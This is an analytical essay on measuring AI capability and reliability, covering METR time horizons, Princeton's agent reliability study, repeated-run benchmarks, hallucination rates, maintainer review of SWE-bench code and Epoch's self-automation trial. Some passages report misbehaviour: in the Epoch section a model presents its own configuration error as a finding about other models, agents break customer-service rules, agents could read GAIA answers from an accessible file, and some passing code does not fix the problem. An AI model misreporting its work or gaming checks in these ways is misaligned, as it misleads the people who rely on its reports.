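METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. A different selection of similar tasks could often double or halve a model's horizon, and the published intervals allow for this. In a later METR analysis, leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. But it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these few. The high scores seem to be real, but they come from a kind of task that happens to suit the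 model.

The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its success rate had gone up. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fit flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it. Changing those failures to successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

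For recent models, using other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also found and corrected a mistake in March 2026. A term in its calculation had been flattening the curves, and correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because somebody overestimated their length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they seem. To estimate how much this matters, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. By this method, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 should be roughly 25–40% shorter, though METR is very unsure and can't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%.

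Most of these adjustments shorten recent horizons, so the published figures for the best models in early 2026 were probably somewhat too high. METR correctly replies that nearly all reasonable alternatives stay within its intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this gives little reassurance about any single figure.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people included. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the ratios between models stay the same, and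 so does the doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler gives the example that METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without more data. Stronger people work faster, so long tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows. Correcting for this would make the models look better, as does counting failed human attempts, which raises horizons by 28–47%.

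Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, also question the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

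Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so the graph probably exaggerates their improvement over those two years. Measurements of progress later in 2025 don't have this problem. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. That rate is based on only two models, and their horizon estimates have wide intervals, but it is close to the rate METR found a year later on longer tasks.

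A more general version of this objection applies to every measure of AI ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. If so, the graph shows that task length grows exponentially, but we can't conclude from it that ability does too. Hours still have an advantage over points on an index, because people can at least picture what a longer task involves.

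### What the hours refer to

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, though many readers take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. METR ignores how long the model takes. On tasks they complete successfully, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts. An agent with a 10-hour horizon might finish a 10-hour task in a few hours, and an agent that runs for a week may be doing something easy. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

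The people METR times also know less about the work than employees would. A programmer who has spent three years on a project can skip most of the reading that a newcomer has to do. METR says its times are probably too long for experts who know the project, and suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. That comparison is fair to the AI, which also starts without context. But to take over a morning's work from an experienced employee, an agent would probably need a horizon well above four hours.

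Critics have also suspected that METR's harness holds the models back. METR tried Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference.

The most serious limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, their instructions define success, and a program can check the result. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work it found that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work. It saw similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and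 warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam tried to quantify the difference. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do on real work inside the companies. Naam used a capability index, a single score computed from many benchmarks, to extend METR's trend to September 2026, and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. By Naam's ratios, the horizon on internal work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

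Part of this gap comes from how the figures were compared. The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation, and it is probably too high. METR's own figure for that autumn was about a working week, presumably at 50% success, and for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. When Naam compares each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. An 80% horizon is also a harsh measure of real work, because some requests are impossible as written. If one request in four lacked information the agent needed, the agent could never reach 80% success, even on short tasks.

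Even so, a factor of 30 or 40 is too large to be explained by a few impossible requests, and it is about what we would expect from METR's remarks on messy work and differences between fields. Naam's point about growth is harder to reconcile with METR's graph. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend. If the horizon on real work had only started lower, it should still have doubled as often. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason not to assume that when the horizon on METR's tasks doubles, the length of ordinary work that people can hand over doubles too.

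## Have AI systems become more reliable?

Time horizons and most benchmark scores depend on a model's average success rate. Someone who wants to hand ordinary work to a model also needs to know whether it will succeed every time, and two models with the same average can differ a lot in how consistently they succeed.

Suppose one agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, while another has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task. Both would score about 90% on a benchmark that runs each task once, so their scores wouldn't show this difference.

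If each agent attempts the same randomly chosen task five times, the steady agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on all five runs, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The erratic agent's chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Outcome consistency also measures this difference. It is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The squared term is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. The steady agent's outcome consistency is 1.00 and the erratic agent's is 0.64.

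The steady agent is better for unattended work, provided that someone first finds out which tasks it can do. A company could try each of its routine jobs a few times, give the agent the ones that worked and keep the rest. The erratic agent would fail one time in ten on every job, so testing it first wouldn't help. But the erratic agent is better if someone can check the results and discard the failures. With five attempts at each, it succeeds at least once on 99.999% of tasks, while the steady agent stays at 90%.

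Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. People have worried that it lags behind ability since at least 2024. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, quotes an essay on the "capability-reliability gap" by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, in which they ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time.

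### The Princeton study

Narayanan and Kapoor later helped to measure the gap. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
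| | Action types | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools sometimes fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Success rate with different data formats and tool names, relative to normal |
| | Rephrasing | Success rate with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
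| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

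All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used as the overall measure of predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models in the study between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench tests airline customer service, using a simulated customer and a database of bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

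The researchers then changed the conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of hitting a simulated fault, such as a timeout. Most models scored close to 1 on the fault test, but it was probably too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in an error that the agent has to deal with.

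After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding too much or changing a booking without permission.

The results are on Princeton HAL's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (HAL stands for Holistic Agent Leaderboard). The table compares the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The GAIA scores come from the group's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench scores come from its page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for the other two models.

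| Measure | GAIA: Haiku | GAIA: GPT-5.2 | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: Haiku | τ-bench: GPT-5.2 | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Rephrasing | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
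| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. If anything, comparing these two models overstates the trend, since Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability produced only small gains in reliability. Whether the reliability gains are small depends on how they are measured, though. The gap to a perfect score fell by about half for reliability and by about two thirds for accuracy.

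Nearly all of the rise in overall reliability between these two models came from predictability, which went from 0.43 to 0.82. Robustness went from 0.92 to 0.96, and consistency stayed at 0.72.

### Do the models know when they will fail?

Calibration improved clearly, but on τ-bench this seems to be mostly because the models succeeded more often, not because they became better at judging their chances of success. An agent that always gives 90% as its confidence is badly calibrated if it succeeds 20% of the time and well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time. The study's plots show severe overconfidence on τ-bench for all models. If a model is always overconfident, its average confidence is its success rate plus its calibration error. This gives about 88% for Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for GPT-5.5, so confidence hardly changed while success rates rose.

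The improvement on GAIA looks more genuine. GPT-5.2 got only a third of the answers right, but its confidence was off by 19 points on average, compared with 62 for Haiku. Some recent models are underconfident instead. Kirgis (2026), a co-author of the study, reports in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that GPT-5.4 gave a confidence of 25% on tasks where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

Even a well-calibrated agent may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On GAIA, discrimination was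 0.73 for Haiku and 0.76 for GPT-5.5, and it got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but for most models there, delegating only the high-confidence cases would have worked about as well as picking cases at random.

AI systems have improved most clearly at following rules. Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 6%. Kirgis found a similar improvement in a simulated customer service test in which another model tried to trick the agent into granting exceptions. Earlier models were easily tricked, and the four most recent ones never were, though human customers may try harder. The remaining violations are only slightly less severe. On a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1, the average was 0.7 for Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds.

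### Does the consistency score measure the right thing?

A model that always fails gets a perfect score on outcome consistency. Haiku's 0.84 on GAIA is therefore unimpressive, since it got only 12.9% of answers right. If a model goes from never solving a set of tasks to solving each of them half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, although it has become far more useful. We should expect outcome consistency to fall and then recover as models improve on hard tasks, so a flat trend could easily hide real progress.

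A fairer comparison uses the same data to work out how likely a run is to succeed if another run of the same task did. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the chance is 80%. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs with different results is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency), which is 25% here. The first run succeeded in half of those pairs, so 12.5% of all pairs are a success followed by a failure. Since 62.8% of runs succeed, 62.8 − 12.5 = 50.3% of pairs are a success followed by another success. Dividing 50.3 by 62.8 gives the 80%.

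By this calculation, the chance of repeating a success on GAIA was about 61% for Haiku, 60% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for GPT-5.5. On τ-bench it was 64%, 89% and 93%, respectively. So a user who has seen one of these agents do a job once has much better reason than in 2024 to expect it to succeed again.

Part of this increase comes from higher ability. For the erratic agent, the chance of repeating a success equals its average success rate, so it would rise whenever that average rose. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from ability, so their score treats consistent failure like consistent success. That's reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what training has changed, but someone deciding whether to hand over a job cares about repeated success, whether it comes from higher ability or greater consistency.

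In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect and that benchmarks keep getting harder. At the same accuracy, one model may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while another fails on different tasks each time. This argument is right, but it only supports comparing models of similar accuracy. A trend from a model with 13% accuracy to one with 63% is still hard to interpret. They also note that some models look more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they fail consistently.

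They also reply to the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may cope better with obstacles. They say users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. This seems fine for choosing a product, but it also means that the overall score is no more authoritative than one with different weights. For example, the score falls when an agent varies the order of its actions, even if every run succeeds.

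Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a conclusion about agents in general. τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so the difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 (0.80) and GPT-5.5 (0.83) could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different reliability profiles.

The researchers corrected two serious problems before the final version. Their original formula gave a score of 0 to every task on which the runs' results differed at all. The agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to and in online copies of the benchmark. According to Princeton HAL, the general trend remained after both corrections.

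### Repeated runs of newer models

In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered only the same 15 models, none released after May. Researchers have run newer models repeatedly on several other benchmarks and counted the tasks on which every run succeeded. Consistent failure does not raise the score on this measure, called pass^k, where k is the number of runs.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, has results for up to eight runs:

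| Model | Success on one run | Success on all four | Success on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 18% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |

If Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance on every task, it would succeed on all eight runs only about 5% of the time. The actual figure is 44%, so it behaves much more like the steady agent than the erratic one. There is a large set of tasks it can nearly always do, and a user could find out which they are. Kimi K3 seems to have almost no such tasks.

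GPT-6 Astra is slightly less consistent here than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But Astra was more consistent than Sol in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Astra succeeded on all 20 runs for 46.9% of tasks, compared with 22.0% for Sol. Astra's success rate on a single run was 58.3%, so requiring it to succeed on all 20 lowered its score by only 11.4 percentage points. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks but on all 20 runs for only 17.6%.

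Whether Opus 5.5 or Astra is more consistent also depends on the work. Opus was far more consistent at auditing, but Astra was more consistent on the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). Astra got full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. But Opus got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A programmer who can test several attempts would do better with Opus, and one who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with Astra. Their average rates of full marks, 26.6% for Opus and 23.4% for Astra, don't show this difference.

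A stable benchmark score doesn't show that an agent performs consistently on individual tasks either. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more from run to run on individual tasks than any other model in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, yet its overall score was the most stable because better results on some tasks offset worse results on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for other agents. When the researchers reran 50 tasks, between 18% and 46% of the results varied, depending on the model, while average scores across all tasks hardly changed. Recorded successes tended to get worse on the rerun and recorded failures tended to get better, as expected if luck had affected the first run.

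Some evidence suggests that reliability has improved over a longer period. When τ-bench came out in 2024, some models' success rates fell by almost half when they had to succeed four times instead of once. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) finds a gentler but still noticeable decline in more recent models. This doesn't hold everywhere, though. Over four runs of *FinancialAuditBench*, Opus 5.5 lost about a quarter of its successes and Astra lost more than half. The chance of repeating a success also rose in the Princeton data, so it seems likely that repeated success has improved a lot since 2024. It is much less clear whether it improved between the spring and autumn of 2026.

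### False statements

A chat model can also state something false with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. An Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, found that the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including false answers and the work of checking them. False answers can also cost companies money. Air Canada had to pay damages after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling.

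There is limited evidence on whether AI systems now make fewer false statements. Kirgis reports that GPT-5.4 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, and that more capable models tended to have higher rates. The test calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that are not correct, including those where the model declines to answer, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that a model makes more false statements.

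Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. A newer model answers 70 correctly, gets 21 wrong and declines 9. It makes fewer false statements, but its hallucination rate is higher, at 21/30, or 70%, because it declines a smaller share of the questions it can't answer correctly. The newer model is probably better for someone who asks a wide range of questions, but probably worse for someone who asks mainly about obscure subjects, where neither model can answer many questions correctly.

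Princeton HAL's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* noted OpenAI's 2025 argument that hallucinations persist because tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one carries no penalty, a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that says it doesn't know. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the problem partly fixable. But one comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 can't establish a trend over 2025 and 2026. Hallucination rates were still high in March 2026, and better calibration on agent tasks doesn't show that chat models have stopped making things up.

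### How small errors compound

Small error rates matter most in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole, the chance of success is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

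Improving a system's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, but it would raise the chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. This is one reason small gains in reliability can matter. Basic mistakes can also spoil difficult work. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary skills, found that reliability was uneven even on these, and it warns that a slip in reading or following a procedure can make later steps fail.

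The same arithmetic applies to whole tasks. Kirgis points out that a 50% success rate is of little use if the work consists of several such tasks in a row. The chance of completing all three of three tasks is 12.5% at that rate, and 51% at 80%, the stricter rate for which METR also publishes time horizons.

The formula often underestimates an agent's chance of finishing a task, because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes. Its effective error rate is then 0.2% per step, which raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 82%. The formula can also underestimate this chance when errors cluster, since ten errors in a single run spoil fewer runs than ten errors spread across ten runs.

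Consistency alone doesn't stop failures from compounding. If a job consists of five different tasks chosen at random, the steady agent has the same 59% chance of completing it as the erratic agent, because any of the five could be one that it can't do. The steady agent's advantage is that its user can learn which tasks not to give it. For a job the user has never tried with the agent, the agent itself would have to recognise which parts it is likely to get wrong and ask for help. On open-ended tasks like those in GAIA, this ability has improved the least.

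## Does AI work meet professional standards?

An agent that passes a test every time may still fall short of what a client or a senior colleague wants, because most of the tests so far use a program or an answer key to judge success. In 2026, several groups compared finished AI work with what a professional would have to deliver, and the results were much worse than most benchmark scores.

### Code that passes the tests

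In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that uses hidden tests to check whether a model has fixed a problem in an open-source project. METR wanted to know how many of the passing changes maintainers would merge into a project's official code. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of them work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one on pytest (a testing tool). METR didn't tell the maintainers where any of the changes came from.

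The maintainers either accepted a change or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work. If they asked for revisions, they said whether the main reason was that the code didn't fix the problem, broke something else, or was badly written, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as rejected. This seems fair, because in a small check the maintainers would have accepted such a change on only 1 of 27 tasks.

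Reviewers are inconsistent, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning they accept its work half as often as the merged human changes. The hidden test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass those tests.

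Acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score after the adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and about 23% were acceptable to the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment.

METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but this treats the 68% as exact. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its own standard error is almost 7 points. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. So the size of the gap is less certain than METR's standard error suggests, but there is very likely a gap.

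Maintainers being fussy about the last details doesn't seem to explain the gap either. They rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change that reached that 80% mark as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The comparison with human work is not quite fair to the models. Human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, while each model had one attempt. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code.

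METR also worked out 50% time horizons by both standards, using estimates of how long each task takes a person:

| Model | Released | Changes that passed the tests and went to review | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
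| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough, because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate. But for four of the five models, the maintainers' standard cuts the horizon by a factor of five or more.

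### Did acceptance stop rising?

METR fitted straight lines to the scores by release date and found that acceptance rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than the test scores. METR calls this only weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release. That restriction removes GPT-5, which passed many tests but wrote code that maintainers disliked. At scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

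Even if the difference is real, acceptance still rose. METR's figures for the difference, 9.6 points per year with the 68% adjustment and 15.5 without it, imply that test scores rose by about 28 points per year on its fitted lines, and adjusted acceptance by about 18.

Entropic Thoughts looked at the same merge rates and argued that they hadn't risen at all since early 2025. The post compared three descriptions of the data: a steadily rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a flat line. It judged them by leave-one-out testing, which works as follows:

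1. Remove one of the five models and fit the line to the other four.
2. Use that line to predict the merge rate of the removed model, and square the error.
3. Repeat this for each of the five models and average the squared errors.

It makes sense to compare descriptions by how well they predict new points, because a complicated one can fit the known points closely and still predict new ones badly. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the rising line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the flat line. The post based its claim that programming ability had been flat for over a year on the flat line's lower error.

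Taking the square roots of these errors shows that the rising line typically missed by about 11.4 percentage points and the flat line by 10.0. All three descriptions predict badly, and the flat line's 1.4-point advantage over the rising line is based on five predictions.

A flat line also has a built-in advantage when there are so few models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model in the sample, while the other four came out within about seven months of each other. The test predicts 3.5 Sonnet's merge rate by fitting a sloped line to those four and extending it back eight months, so small errors in their merge rates can cause a large error in the prediction. The flat line predicts their average, which is less sensitive to those errors.

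Suppose merge rates (before the 68% adjustment) truly rose by 12 percentage points per year, about the slope of METR's line, and each model's measured rate was typically 7 points off that trend. Some of that scatter would come from testing on only 95 tasks, and some from models like GPT-5 that are unusually weak at style. With these five release dates, the expected squared error is about 0.0116 for a rising line and 0.0107 for a flat one. The flat line would therefore have the smaller expected error even though merge rates were rising fairly fast.

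The flat line also did better than the step, although the post says there may have been a step up in late 2024, and METR reports a large increase in acceptance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the test can't detect that increase, its failure to detect a smaller one later in 2025 is very weak evidence that there wasn't one. The level stretch that the post points to runs from February to September 2025, which is less than a full year.

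The reanalysis is right that METR's data don't establish a rise in merge rates during 2025, but its conclusion that there was no rise doesn't follow. Data from five models can reveal a very large change but can't distinguish moderate improvement from none.

One commenter on the Entropic Thoughts post suggested that the trend would be clearer if METR had used only flagship models, instead of mixing Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with the larger Opus 4 and with GPT-5. This doesn't fit the results very well, because Opus 4 and GPT-5 had shorter time horizons by the maintainers' standard than either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better objection is that the newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, while many programmers noticed a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Another commenter thought most of the steady improvement was in harnesses. METR ran every model in the same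 harness, so its study would not have measured this.

A merge rate also doesn't measure improvement in work that maintainers still reject. Suppose one model fails the tests on 45 of 100 tasks, writes working but ugly code on 15, and gets 40 changes accepted. Its successor fails the tests on 30, writes working but ugly code on 30, and also gets 40 accepted. The merge rate is the same, but the second model has solved 15 more problems, and a maintainer could probably make many of those changes acceptable with a few comments.

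METR found that maintainers' acceptance of code changes hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main change was better-written code. Acceptance had risen a lot earlier, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

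How much it matters that working code is badly written depends on who has to maintain it. Volunteers who will maintain a large project for another decade have good reason to reject such code. One commenter, by contrast, automatically merges every AI-written change in a one-person project and deals with any problems later. For that programmer, the test score is probably the better guide.

Some evidence suggests that models have kept improving by the stricter standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about one and a half times as much as Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 2.0, where a change also has to be good enough to merge. The benchmark's tasks differ from METR's, so the scores can't be added to METR's trend line, but they make it unlikely that progress on mergeable code has stopped.

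### Epoch AI's own jobs

Most office work lacks software's unusually clear standards and has no hidden tests to check it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. The researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job in February 2026. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

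*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to the rest of the organisation in October. The researchers gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

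Epoch graded the results with rubrics listing what it would expect of an employee's work on the same task. A model's score is the share of rubric items its work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even on well-defined tasks.

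The leading models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required them to infer a style from examples or decide what was worth doing. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

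An employee who made that last mistake would have written a report that looks finished but is wrong. Someone would have to read it closely, notice the problem and run the experiment again, which could easily take longer than doing the work properly the first time. A rubric may still give the report credit for its structure, charts and clear prose.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as nearly two thirds of the way to automation. The models may have satisfied only the easy items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if an employee had submitted it.

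A model's average score on a rubric can be much higher than the share of its work that satisfies every item. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a model satisfies each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per item, it would almost never satisfy all 20. At 95%, it would do so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real items aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the task will fail many of them at once. But the calculation suggests that a model could improve steadily for a long time while producing few acceptable results, and that tasks could then become automatable quite suddenly.

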